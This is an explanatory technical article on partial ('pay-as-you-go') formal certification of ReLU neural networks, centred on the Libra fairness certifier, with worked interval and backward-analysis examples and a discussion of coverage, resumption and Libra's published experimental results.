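# Pay-as-you-go certification of neural networks: trading scalability against precision and resuming partial analyses

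## Neural network certificates and why they can be partial

Pay-as-you-go certification proves properties of neural networks over a region whose size depends on the computing power available. A conventional verifier tries to settle a property for a whole set of inputs at once. A pay-as-you-go certifier divides the set into regions, settles the property in as many as its resources allow, and leaves the rest until more time or processors are available. Each region is a box that gives a range for every input feature, such as age between 30 and 45 and income between 20,000 and 40,000. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2020) introduced the phrase in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* to describe Libra, their tool for checking whether a network's decisions depend on a sensitive attribute such as age or race.

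People settle for a proof about part of the input space because the way neural networks compute often makes a proof about all of it infeasible.

### ReLU networks and activation patterns

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, x). If the sum is positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged and the neuron is on. If the sum is negative, ReLU replaces it with zero and the neuron is off.

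*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes a small network that outputs the larger of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its three hidden neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), and the output adds the first two and subtracts the third. Bollig then swaps in weights like 0.33 and −1.03, and it is no longer clear what function the network computes.

Such a network is hard to analyse because its ReLU neurons switch on and off. Once we know which are on and which are off, only multiplication and addition remain, and the network is a linear function. The list of on and off states is called an activation pattern. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns. That is 16 for the four hidden neurons in Urban and colleagues' example, and about 10³⁰ for a network of a hundred neurons, which is small by modern standards. Many patterns correspond to no input, and Libra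 takes advantage of that, but an exact analysis still has to determine which ones.

Complexity theory also traces the difficulty to the activation patterns. A verifier looking for a violation must determine whether some allowed input leads to an output in a given set. This problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can always solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in an earlier proof of this result and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The paper's argument also shows that once the right activation pattern is known, the rest is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Trying every pattern therefore takes polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons is bounded. Similarly, the central check in *Hyperlyve* (2026),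 a method for certifying that a dynamical system is stable, is co-NP-complete unless the corner points of every activation region are known, in which case it takes polynomial time.

The number of neurons that can switch on or off depends on how much of the input space the property covers. Much verification research has dealt with local robustness, which requires a classifier to keep the same label for every input within a small distance δ of a given input, such as an image. Many neurons stay on or stay off throughout such a small region. A global property covers the entire input space, where far fewer neurons stay fixed, and Urban and colleagues regard global properties as much harder to verify because of this wider scope. One cannot simply enlarge δ until the region covers the whole input space. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) point out in *FairQuant* that robustness over the whole space would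 require the classifier to give every input the same label, which would make it useless.

### Soundness, precision and splitting

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property does not hold. Even a tool that returns "unknown" for every question is sound. An analysis is exact if the set of behaviours it computes is the same as the network's actual set of behaviours.

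Sound tools mostly work with supersets of the values a network can produce. An abstract domain represents sets of values so that a computer can push a whole set through the network in one pass, but it includes some values that the network never produces. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. The simplest domain keeps an interval for each neuron, from its lowest to its highest possible value. Polyhedra keep linear inequalities that relate neurons to one another, which takes more computation but loses less precision. A tool can go further and keep a separate polyhedron for each side of every ReLU. Urban and colleagues note that this is exact for ReLU networks but, applied naively, has to explore all 2ⁿ paths.

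(The guarantees refer to networks that calculate with real numbers. Computers round, and Urban and colleagues add that for floating-point networks only domains built for floating-point arithmetic remain sound.)

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes intervals as gaining efficiency by giving up precision. A network with one ReLU neuron is enough to show this trade-off. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, its hidden layer contains the ReLU neuron and a node that passes x on unchanged, and its output is y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x. The true output always lies between 0 and 0.5. Suppose we want to prove that y is greater than −0.3.

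| Region for x | Interval for ReLU(x) | Interval for −0.5x | Computed bounds on y | True range of y | Verdict on y > −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | undecided |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | certified |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | undecided |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.25 to 0 | −0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 | certified |
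| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to −0.25 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.5 | certified |

The lower bound of −0.5 in the first row would need ReLU(x) = 0 and x = 1 at the same time, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic allows it because it treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. Cutting the input range in half proves the property on the left half, and cutting the right half again finishes the proof. A richer domain would have made the second cut unnecessary. Between 0 and 1 the neuron is always active, so a domain that tracks formulas gets y = x − 0.5x = 0.5x and therefore the exact bounds. Finer splits and better domains are two ways to gain the same precision. If the budget had run out after the first cut, the analysis would still have proved the property on the left half of the input range.

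Branch and bound turns this into a search. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the combination of fast bounds with splitting as the way current leading verifiers regain completeness, that is, the ability to reach a yes or a no eventually. In outline:

1. Put the whole problem on a list.
2. Take a subproblem off the list and compute sound bounds on the network's output over it.
3. If the bounds satisfy the property, mark the subproblem as proved and go to step 6.
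4. If they do not, take the suspected violation that the bounds suggest and run the network on it. If the violation is real, stop: the property is false.
5. If it was a false alarm, split the subproblem in two, either by cutting the input box or by fixing one undetermined neuron on in one half and off in the other. Put both halves on the list.
6. If the list is empty, the property is true everywhere. Otherwise go back to step 2.

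Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) trace a run on a small network with two inputs in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. The bounding step gives each problem a score, and a positive score means the problem is proved. The original problem scores −2.1 with a false alarm, so the procedure splits it. Both halves also raise false alarms, so it splits them again. Of the four resulting subproblems, two score 0.4 and are proved, one scores −0.3 with another false alarm, and one scores −1.4 with a real counterexample, which ends the search.

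Splitting helps because a linear function fits a curved or kinked one better over a smaller stretch, as the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains. It adds that the choice of which input to cut can greatly affect how much the bounds improve. But each round of cuts can double the number of pieces.

### Dependency fairness and the three verdicts

Libra checks for dependency fairness, which means that changing only the sensitive inputs never changes the classification. Kim and colleagues call this individual fairness. Urban and colleagues chose the definition partly because it only requires comparing the network's own decisions with each other, without an expert to say which decision is right. They do not try to judge whether a dependence is wrongful. If a lender meant the network to treat older applicants for large loans differently, Libra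 would report that dependence in the same way as an accidental one.

Kim and colleagues illustrate it with a toy hiring network. The inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, gender (0 for female, 1 for male) and years of experience from 0 to 5, and the network recommends hiring if its output is above zero. For a woman and a man who both scored 1 in the interview and have three years of experience, the output is 0.12 for her and −0.48 for him. The network recommends hiring only her, so this pair is a counterexample. If both have five years of experience, both outputs are negative and the network recommends neither, which counts as fair treatment under this definition, as would recommending both.

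The 60 possible applicants form 30 pairs who differ only in gender. Over all applicants, the bounds on the output are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.368 for men. Both intervals contain zero, so the analysis cannot determine any applicant's label. Kim and colleagues then split off the applicants with interview scores of 4 and 5. Their bounds are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men, all positive, so all of these applicants get an offer regardless of gender. They make up 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40% of the space. A further split certifies the applicants with a score of 3, which adds another 20%.

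Each part of the input space thus ends up with one of three verdicts. It is certified if the analysis has proved that the property holds there, falsified if it has proved that the property fails there, and undecided otherwise. The shares always satisfy

certified + falsified + undecided = 100%.

Coverage is the sum of the first two, the share of inputs on which the analysis reached a result. In the hiring example, it is 60% after two splits, all of it certified. Kim and colleagues prove that the certified share never exceeds the share of inputs the network treats fairly, and that the falsified share never exceeds the share it treats unfairly. The undecided share is therefore an upper limit on what is still unknown. All of these are shares of the space of possible inputs, which may not match shares of actual applicants.

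Checking the 30 pairs by hand shows that 24 get equal treatment and six do not, so the certified 60% is a valid lower bound on the true 80%. All six unequal pairs are among the applicants with scores of 1 or 2, along with six equal pairs. Because that region contains both kinds, better bounds alone could never give it a single verdict. FairQuant calls a region falsified only if every pair in it gets unequal treatment, so it has to keep dividing this one until the equal and unequal pairs are in different boxes.

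The proof for the 40% certified after the first split holds whatever the analysis later finds among the low scorers, because a statement of the form "for every input in this region, the property holds" doesn't depend on inputs outside the region. Fairness is defined over pairs of inputs, so a region has to contain both members of each pair. Libra and FairQuant ensure this by never splitting the input space along the sensitive attribute. Urban and colleagues can therefore state their main theorem for a fraction C of the input space. If the analysis finds no bias in C, the network is fair over C.

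Verifiers built to give a yes-or-no answer usually discard this kind of result. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules of the annual verification competition, which make this convention explicit. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown", a timeout or a crash earns nothing. A tool that has proved 99% of its subproblems when time runs out therefore earns nothing. This is reasonable enough for local robustness, since a proof that covers only most of the surroundings of one image is of little use. It suits global properties badly, and for them a counterexample is hardly more informative than a timeout. Kim and colleagues tested the competition's 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, on fairness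 by joining two copies of a network, one for each gender. It found counterexamples within seconds and classified the networks as unfair, but gave no indication of whether the problem affected one applicant in a million or half of them.

### Budgets fixed in advance and budgets cut short

If partial results count, it matters when they become available. Research on anytime algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run, distinguishes between contract and interruptible algorithms. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) defines a contract algorithm as one that must know its running time in advance. It sets its internal parameters to fit that time and may have no answer if stopped early. An interruptible algorithm can stop at any moment and return the best answer so far. Contract algorithms tend to be easier to design, and running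 one repeatedly with longer time limits makes it interruptible, though this repeats some work.

Certifiers can resemble either interruptible or contract algorithms, with coverage measuring the quality of the answer. FairQuant is close to interruptible because it updates its three percentages after every region. Libra loosely resembles a contract algorithm because the user sets two limits before the run, which determine which regions it will attempt. However, the limits are not in seconds, and nobody can predict how long a given pair will take. The extensions that Bernstein and colleagues left for later include algorithms whose running time grows unpredictably with their parameters, and algorithms that save information from one run to speed up the next. A certifier that returns to its excluded regions with a bigger budget needs to save information in this way.

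## Libra: two limits decide which regions are analysed

Libra first runs a fast but imprecise forward pre-analysis, then a backward analysis. The backward analysis determines exactly which inputs lead to each output class, but its computation can double with every ReLU neuron that might be either on or off. The pre-analysis therefore looks for regions where few enough neurons can switch for the backward analysis to be practical.

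The user sets two limits that control which regions Libra passes to the backward analysis. The neuron limit, U, is the largest number of undetermined neurons that such a region may have. A neuron is undetermined in a region if the pre-analysis cannot show that it is always on or always off there. The size limit, L, is the smallest width to which Libra may cut a region. If a region of that width still has more than U undetermined neurons, Libra excludes it until the user raises U or lowers L.

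### The forward pre-analysis

The procedure is Algorithm 2 in Urban and colleagues' paper. The user supplies the network, the sensitive inputs, the two limits, an abstract domain for each analysis, and Y, the set of inputs to examine. Y is the whole input space unless the user narrows it to a particular group, for example to check whether the network treats Hispanic applicants over 45 differently by gender. Continuous inputs run from 0 to 1, so L = 0.25 means a quarter of an input's range.

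The pre-analysis keeps a list of regions, which at first contains only Y. It removes a region from the list and propagates it through the network in a domain that needs little computation, such as intervals. At each ReLU neuron, it computes the range of the incoming sum. The neuron is on throughout the region if the whole range is at or above zero, off if the whole range is at or below zero, and undetermined if zero is in the range's interior. The pass produces bounds on the outputs and an activation pattern that records only the neurons fixed on or off. If k neurons are undetermined, the pattern represents up to 2ᵏ complete patterns. Urban and colleagues based the method on the observation that a fairly small number of these partial patterns usually covers the whole input space.

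Libra then tests the region, in this order:

1. If the output bounds leave only one possible class, changing the sensitive input cannot change the classification, and Libra certifies the region on the spot.
2. If the region has at most U undetermined neurons, Libra queues it for the backward analysis. Urban and colleagues call such a region feasible.
3. If the region has more than U undetermined neurons and has already shrunk to width L, Libra excludes it.
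4. Otherwise Libra halves the region along one of the non-sensitive inputs and puts both halves back on the list.

Libra checks the neuron limit before the minimum width L, so a region at the minimum width still goes to the backward analysis if it meets the neuron limit. L therefore affects only regions with too many undetermined neurons.

U limits the computation in each backward run, which must cover up to 2ᵁ combinations of neuron states for every output class. L limits the number of regions. Cutting d continuous inputs down to width L gives (1/L)ᵈ regions. With L = 0.25, that is four regions for one input and over a million for ten.

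### From activation patterns to biased inputs

The backward analysis starts at the output, with a statement such as "the score for approval is higher than the score for refusal". Intervals cannot express this comparison, but polyhedra can, since it is a linear inequality.

The analysis carries the inequality back through the layers, replacing each neuron with the weighted sum that feeds it. If the activation pattern fixes a ReLU neuron's state, the analysis follows only that case. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the polyhedron, one for each state. At the input layer, this leaves a collection of polyhedra that together contain the inputs leading to approval. A second run, starting from the opposite inequality, does the same for refusal. Libra keeps the polyhedra in each collection separate ("disjunctive") because merging them into one larger shape would include inputs that belong to the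 other class.

Libra then tests for fairness by restricting both collections to the region under test and dropping the sensitive input from their description, an operation called projection. Urban and colleagues give the example of a lender that refuses applicants over 60 who ask for more than 10,000 and approves everyone else. Without age, the refused amounts are those above 10,000, but the approved amounts include any sum, because a younger applicant can borrow any sum. The two sets overlap above 10,000, so the decision depends on age for those amounts. If the projections did not overlap, Libra would certify the region.

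For ReLU networks this test is exact in both directions, so every overlap contains real pairs of people whom the network treats differently. Algorithm 2 still labels an overlap "maybe biased" because it also accepts less precise domains. Even disjunctive polyhedra can only approximate smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. For networks that use these functions, a reported bias could therefore be a false alarm, although a certificate remains valid.

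The percentage of biased inputs is less exact than the verdict. Libra encloses each biased set in a box and measures the box, which can include fair inputs when there are several non-sensitive features. By default, it also assumes that all inputs are equally likely, but a user who knows their actual distribution can supply it.

One backward run can cover several regions. Suppose neurons A, B and C are always active in one region, but only A and B are always active in another. Every combination of neuron states possible with A, B and C fixed as active is also possible with only A and B fixed, so a run for the second region covers both. The 2020 version of Libra grouped such regions, but it tested the regions in each group one after another while other processors were idle. *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Mazzucato and Urban, 2021) dropped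 the grouping. Libra may now analyse the same pattern more than once, but on the instance shown in the paper, the backward analysis took about 5 minutes instead of 22.

### Why one region's result does not depend on another's

Because Libra never cuts along a sensitive input, any two inputs that together could violate dependency fairness lie in the same region. Urban and colleagues state as a lemma that a network is fair over Y if and only if, within each region, the projections of different output classes do not overlap. Processors can therefore work on regions in any order without exchanging results, and Libra can return to an excluded region without reanalysing the others.

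The lemma needs a slightly stronger condition than the one Urban and colleagues state, which is that every sensitive value occurs somewhere in each region. For example, with two loan sizes, small and large, and two ages, young and old, one region could contain (small, young) and (large, old), and the other (small, old) and (large, young). Both regions contain both ages, but neither contains two applicants who differ only in age, so both would pass the test whatever the network did. The lemma needs each region to contain every age for every loan size in it. Libra's boxes always meet this condition because they span the full range of each sensitive input.

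The paper's definition of fairness for continuous inputs has a similar mismatch. For age, it divides the range into bins and requires that any outcome possible in one bin also be possible in the others, with the remaining features unchanged. A network that approved some applicants and refused others within every age bin would meet this definition, but the projection test would flag it. The test is stricter, so its certificates also hold under the paper's definition.

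The soundness theorem guarantees fairness over the completed part C when Algorithm 2 reports no bias. The proof uses the fact that the polyhedra for each class contain all the inputs in C that lead to that class, and possibly others. If the projections of these sets do not overlap, the projections of the true sets cannot overlap either. The theorem does not cover excluded regions.

Read literally, the theorem also does not cover a run that finds any bias, because it assumes that the list of biased sets is empty. The lemma covers such runs. Applying the theorem with Y set to a single region certifies that region regardless of what Libra finds elsewhere.

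### The credit example with U = 2 and L = 0.25

Urban and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a network that approves or refuses credit. Its inputs are the requested amount c and the applicant's age a, both scaled to between 0 and 1, and age is the sensitive input. Two hidden layers have two ReLU neurons each:

```
x11 = ReLU(-0.31c + 0.99a - 0.63)
x12 = ReLU(-1.25c - 0.64a + 1.88)
x21 = ReLU(0.40·x11 + 1.21·x12)
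x22 = ReLU(0.64·x11 + 0.69·x12 - 0.39)
refuse  = 0.26·x21 + 0.33·x22 + 0.45
approve = 1.42·x21 + 0.40·x22 - 0.45
```

These are the weights in Mazzucato and Urban's paper. The diagram in the 2020 paper has 1.68 instead of 1.88 as the bias of x12, but the slides by Urban and colleagues for the same work have 1.88. The diagram must be wrong, because with 1.68 unequal treatment would begin at c ≈ 0.39, inside the half of the input space that the paper certifies as fair.

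The pre-analysis examines five regions, each spanning the full range of ages. The table gives the range of the sum entering each ReLU neuron, computed with intervals.

| Amount c | x11 | x12 | x21 | x22 | Undetermined | What Libra does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.94 to 0.36 | −0.01 to 1.88 | 0 to 2.42 | −0.39 to 1.14 | 3 | splits |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.79 to 0.36 | 0.62 to 1.88 | 0.74 to 2.42 | 0.03 to 1.14 | 1 | backward analysis |
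| 0.5 to 1 | −0.94 to 0.21 | −0.01 to 1.26 | 0 to 1.60 | −0.39 to 0.61 | 3 | splits |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.86 to 0.21 | 0.30 to 1.26 | 0.37 to 1.60 | −0.18 to 0.61 | 2 | backward analysis |
| 0.75 to 1 | −0.94 to 0.13 | −0.01 to 0.94 | 0 to 1.19 | −0.39 to 0.34 | 3 | excludes |

The sum entering x21 is never negative, so Mazzucato and Urban count this neuron as always on. The 2020 text counts it as undetermined on the whole input space, which makes four undetermined neurons instead of three. With U = 2, Libra makes the same cuts with either count.

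In the lower half of the amounts, interval analysis puts the refusal score between 0.65 and 1.45 and the approval score between 0.62 and 3.44. These ranges overlap, so intervals alone do not show which score is higher, and the region needs the backward analysis even though it has only one undetermined neuron.

The backward analysis begins with the condition for approval, approve > refuse. Collecting terms gives

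1.16·x21 + 0.07·x22 > 0.90.

When x21 and x22 are both on, substituting their formulas turns this into

0.5088·x11 + 1.4519·x12 > 0.9273.

We can follow the rest by hand because an older applicant never gets a better result than a younger one who asks for the same amount. Each unit increase in a raises x11 by at most 0.99, which adds at most 0.504 to the left side, and lowers x12 by 0.64, which subtracts 0.929. The direction is the same when x22 is off. When x12 is off, which happens only near c = 1 and a = 1, the output is a refusal anyway. For each amount, we therefore only need to compare the oldest and youngest applicants.

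For the oldest applicant, a = 1, so x11 = 0.36 − 0.31c and x12 = 1.24 − 1.25c near the boundary. The condition for approval becomes

1.9835 − 1.9726c > 0.9273, or c < 0.5354.

Applicants of every age can therefore borrow up to 0.5354. Libra certifies the region from 0 to 0.5 and finds bias in the next one, from 0.5354 to 0.75. The biased part covers 0.75 − 0.5354 = 0.2146 of the input space, or about 21.5%. Libra covers 75% of the space in total, of which 53.5 percentage points are fair. The remaining 25% is undecided.

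The biased share includes whole slices of the input space. At c = 0.6, for instance, the network approves applicants up to an age of about 0.77 and refuses older ones. All ages at that amount count as biased, because each applicant would get a different decision at some other age.

### Raising U to 3, or lowering L

The region from 0.75 to 1 has three undetermined neurons, so it becomes feasible at U = 3. (If x21 counted as undetermined there too, it would need U = 4.) The oldest applicant is already refused throughout this region, so what matters is the largest amount the youngest can borrow. With a = 0, x11 is off and x12 = 1.88 − 1.25c. The condition for approval becomes

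1.4519 × (1.88 − 1.25c) > 0.9273, or c < 0.9931.

Above 0.9931 the network refuses everyone, so it treats everyone equally. The newly found bias runs from 0.75 to 0.9931 and covers 24.31% of the input space. Together with the first round's 21.46%, this matches the 45.76% that Mazzucato and Urban report, allowing for rounding. Coverage is now 100%, and the certified share has grown from 53.5% to 54.2%. Almost all of the excluded quarter is biased, compared with 29% of the part analysed first.

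A fresh run at U = 3 would have taken less computation than the two rounds together. The whole input space has only three undetermined neurons, so Libra would accept it without splitting. The next table compares this run with the two rounds and with the alternative of keeping U = 2 and halving L to 0.125. It counts polyhedra per output class, without grouping. The counts are upper limits because some polyhedra would turn out to be empty.

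| Run | Forward passes | Polyhedra per class | Coverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, U = 2, L = 0.25 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 75% |
| Resumption with U = 3 | 1 | 8 | 100% |
| Fresh run with U = 3 | 1 | 8 | 100% |
| Resumption with L = 0.125 | 3 | 4 | 87.5% |
| Fresh run with L = 0.125 | 7 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 87.5% |

When U rises to 3, resuming the analysis takes as much work as starting again. Libra performs the same backward analysis in both cases, because the excluded region and the whole input space have the same activation pattern, with x21 active and every other node undetermined. The only difference is the box to which Libra restricts the result. The only benefit of the first run is that the user had an answer for 75% of the input space earlier.

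If L is lowered, a fresh run would repeat every earlier cut and analyse the same two regions again before reaching anything new. A resumed run starts with the excluded quarter and halves it. The part from 0.75 to 0.875 has two undetermined neurons and is feasible, while the part from 0.875 to 1 still has three.

On larger networks, either approach could work better when U is raised. A fresh run might replace hundreds of small regions with a few large ones, but each extra undetermined neuron can double the work of analysing a region. Resumption keeps the small regions that are already complete and does this extra work only on the remaining regions.

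Lowering L can never bring this example to full coverage at U = 2. Above c = 0.992, the neurons x11, x12 and x22 are each on for some ages and off for others. Every slice spans all ages, so every slice above 0.992 has three undetermined neurons, however thin it is. The network refuses everyone above 0.9931, but even on a very thin slice the intervals for the two scores overlap, so the pre-analysis can't certify the slice directly either. With L = 0, Libra would keep halving these slices forever. Urban and colleagues ran into this problem when they set L to 0 in experiments to guarantee full coverage, and they had to choose a U for each network that was large enough for the splitting to stop.

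### Why wider limits never shrink coverage

In the credit example, both ways of widening the limits increased coverage. In general, widening them may leave coverage unchanged but cannot reduce it, provided that the splitting order is fixed and no analysis runs out of time.

For a fixed abstract domain and a fixed rule for choosing each cut, all the regions that Libra could produce form a single tree, with Y at the top and two halves below each region. L and U do not affect the number of undetermined neurons in a region, its width, or whether the forward pass leaves only one class.

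We compare a run with limits U and L to a wider run with limits U′ ≥ U and L′ ≤ L. Any input that the narrower run covers lies in a completed region R.

1. The narrower run split every region above R on the path down from Y. It would have excluded any that had shrunk to width L, so all of them are wider than L and therefore wider than L′. The wider run excludes none of them.
2. Following the same path, the wider run either completes one of these larger regions, which also contains the input, or arrives at R.
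3. At R, either only one class is possible or there are at most U undetermined neurons, which is also at most U′. The wider run therefore completes R.

In each case the wider run covers the input, so its coverage is at least as large. The backward analysis is exact for ReLU networks, so the wider run does not change whether a part is fair or biased. The true sizes of the certified and falsified parts therefore cannot shrink either, although Libra's box estimate of the biased share may change between runs.

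Both conditions matter in practice. The 2020 version cycles through the non-sensitive inputs in turn, but the 2021 version picks one at random for each cut, so two fresh runs can produce different trees, and the one with wider limits might choose worse cuts. Mazzucato and Urban average five runs per experiment because of this randomness. Time limits matter because a higher U lets Libra accept regions that are larger and take more computation to analyse. If the backward analysis of such a region doesn't finish, Libra loses the whole region, including parts that a run with narrower limits would have completed.

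Resumption avoids both problems by leaving the completed regions unchanged and analysing only the excluded ones. Even a badly chosen cut or an interrupted second round cannot reduce the coverage already achieved.

### What a run leaves for the next one

Algorithm 2 returns the completed regions, the biased sets, a flag that is true if it found no bias, and the excluded regions, each stored with its activation pattern. Subtracting the number of fixed neurons in that pattern from the total gives the smallest U that would make the region feasible, which is useful for planning. In the credit example, the smallest U for the excluded quarter is 4 − 1 = 3.

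The software does not save this list in a form that a later run can load. According to the README of *Libra*, the code repository by Urban and Mazzucato, the tool prints the certified, biased and excluded regions to standard output while it runs. The documented options set the abstract domain, the two limits, how far Libra may widen those limits automatically during a run, and the number of processors. None of them saves or reloads the excluded regions. The archived 2021 release by Mazzucato and Urban has the same options.

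A user can still resume by hand. Urban and colleagues suggest running Libra again with Y restricted to the excluded part. To restrict Y, the user adds an assumption about the inputs at the start of the Python file that describes the network. For the credit example, the assumption would limit c to between 0.75 and 1, and the new run would use U = 3. (The paper's sentence on this recommends "a higher L or a lower U", which is the wrong way round, but the paper has it right elsewhere.) This is easy with one excluded region, but a run that leaves hundreds would need a script to read the printed output and launch the new runs. In 2020 Urban and colleagues left automating this to future work.

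The second run can also use a more precise abstract domain while keeping the same limits. The repository includes a small test network with one continuous input and one sensitive categorical input. With the interval domain and the limits U = 4 and L = 1/64, Libra certifies 23.4% of the network's input space, finds bias in 71.9% and excludes the remaining 4.7%, three slices of the minimum width. With a domain that tracks linear relations between neurons, Libra covers the whole space at the same limits and finds bias in 73.4%.

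Even a script that reloaded the excluded regions would have to repeat some of the backward analysis because, as Mazzucato and Urban note, the polyhedra library they use cannot serialise its results (convert them into a form that a program can store or send to another process). In the credit example, lowering L to 0.125 makes the region from 0.75 to 0.875 feasible, with the same activation pattern as the region from 0.5 to 0.75. The polyhedra from the first run would therefore need only a quick restriction to the new box, but a later run has to compute them again.

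## How Libra's coverage changed with budget, network size and query

Urban and colleagues tested Libra on networks they trained on four public datasets about credit, income and criminal records. They started every run from scratch with fixed limits, so the experiments show how much of the input space a given budget covers, but not how much work resuming a partial analysis would save.

### Data, networks and planted bias

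Real data already contains bias, which would have made Libra's findings hard to interpret, so Urban and colleagues built fair versions of the datasets. To remove racial bias, for example, they kept only the largest racial group, deleted duplicate and contradictory entries, and copied the group once for every other race, changing only the race. In the resulting data, people who differ only in race have the same outcome.

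The networks had between 10 and 1,280 hidden neurons, and many had 20, in four layers of five. Libra ran on a 12-core Intel Xeon machine with 48 GB of memory. In the experiments on network size and on queries, Urban and colleagues stopped each run after 13 hours. They let some other runs go longer, one for almost 71 hours.

They first checked whether Libra's bias percentages respond to bias that they had planted. In a fair version of the German Credit data, they gave bad credit scores at random to people aged 60 or over who asked for more than 1,000 euros. They stopped when 20% of the entries had a counterpart that differed only in age and outcome. They then trained eight networks on the fair data and eight on the biased data, and set L = 0 for full coverage. For loans above 1,000 euros, the median share of the input space with age bias was 6.72% in the networks trained on fair data and 23.41%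 in the others, about 3.5 times as much. (The preprint by Urban and colleagues puts this at about three times, but its figures for budget, network size, queries and processors match the published ones.)

However, the two groups of networks overlap. Those trained on fair data range from 2.21% to 14.96% and those trained on biased data from 4.52% to 33.19%, so a network at 10% could belong to either group. Even the networks trained on fair data were somewhat biased. Urban and colleagues attribute this remaining bias to training, since the data covers only a small part of the input space and does not determine how the network behaves elsewhere.

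A second test used COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for reoffending, with bias against African Americans deliberately added. Among people under 25, the median racial bias was about three times as high in the networks trained on the biased data. Age bias among men hardly changed, as expected, since none had been added.

### Sixteen budgets for one network

To measure the effect of the limits, Urban and colleagues trained one network on the Japanese Credit Screening data, which they had made fair with respect to gender. The network has 17 inputs and 20 hidden neurons and classifies 86% of cases correctly. They ran Libra on it with four values of L, four of U and three domains for the pre-analysis.

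The interval domain is the least precise of the three. The symbolic domain also represents each neuron as a linear formula, so it can capture when two terms depend on the same input. According to Mazzucato and Urban, it replaces the output of an undetermined ReLU with a new variable between zero and the neuron's upper bound, which loses the connection to the inputs. DeepPoly, which other researchers designed to prove local robustness, keeps part of that connection. It bounds each neuron between two linear formulas. For an undetermined ReLU, the upper bound is a sloping line and the lower bound is either zero or the incoming sum, whichever fits more tightly.

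The table gives coverage and running time on 12 cores for six of the 16 budgets.

| L | U | Intervals | Symbolic | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 15.28% in 8 s | 58.33% in 1 min 26 s | 69.79% in 3 min 18 s |
| 0.5 | 10 | 79.86% in 34 min | 93.06% in 43 min | 96.88% in 44 min |
| 0.25 | 4 | 59.09% in 55 min | 95.94% in 55 min | 98.26% in 14 min |
| 0.25 | 10 | 99.54% in 1 h 35 min | 99.98% in 1 h 2 min | 100.00% in 35 min |
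| 0 | 4 | 100.00% in 6 h 13 min | 100.00% in 40 min | 100.00% in 17 min |
| 0 | 10 | 100.00% in 1 h 41 min | 100.00% in 1 h 2 min | 100.00% in 31 min |

Coverage grows with the budget in every column, but it also depends on how precise the pre-analysis is. At L = 0.25 and U = 4, replacing intervals with DeepPoly raises coverage from 59% to 98% and reduces the time by almost three quarters. A more precise pre-analysis certifies more regions immediately and needs fewer cuts before the remaining ones meet the neuron limit. At L = 0 and U = 4, the pre-analysis sends 15,446 regions to the backward analysis with intervals, 885 with the symbolic domain and 425 with DeepPoly.

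For this network, halving L to cut the regions more finely also took less time than raising U. DeepPoly initially covered 70% in three minutes. Raising U to 10 increased coverage to 97% in 44 minutes, while halving L increased it to 98% in 14 minutes.

Urban and colleagues repeated all these runs on 4 cores and on 24 virtual processors. Libra cut the inputs in a different order each time, so the number of regions varied. The smallest interval run, for instance, completed 37 regions on one machine and 44 on another. Coverage was still the same to two decimals in every setting. For intervals, this is because Libra cuts a difficult region down to the same smallest boxes whatever the order, and shrinking a box never loosens its interval bounds. A box inside a larger region that meets the limit therefore also meets the limit by itself.

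The order still affects how much work a run takes, and Urban and colleagues left finding a good order to later research. *ReCIPH* (2022), a heuristic from the same project, splits the inputs that seem most likely to influence the outputs. On benchmarks such as ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it reduced the number of subproblems by up to one or two orders of magnitude.

### Why a larger U can shorten a run

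In the table, raising U from 4 to 10 with intervals and L = 0 cuts the running time from more than 6 hours to 1 hour 41 minutes, even though it allows the backward analysis up to 64 times as many combinations of neuron states per region. A larger U lets Libra accept regions earlier, while they are still large, so far fewer of them reach the backward analysis. Dividing the running time by the number of regions that do reach it separates this effect from the change in work per region. All the runs in the next table have L = 0 and reach full coverage.

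| Domain | Regions sent to the backward analysis, U = 4 | Same, U = 10 | Running time per region, U = 4 | Same, U = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 15,446 | 475 | 1.5 s | 12.8 s |
| Symbolic | 885 | 192 | 2.7 s | 19.4 s |
| DeepPoly | 425 | 91 | 2.4 s | 20.4 s |

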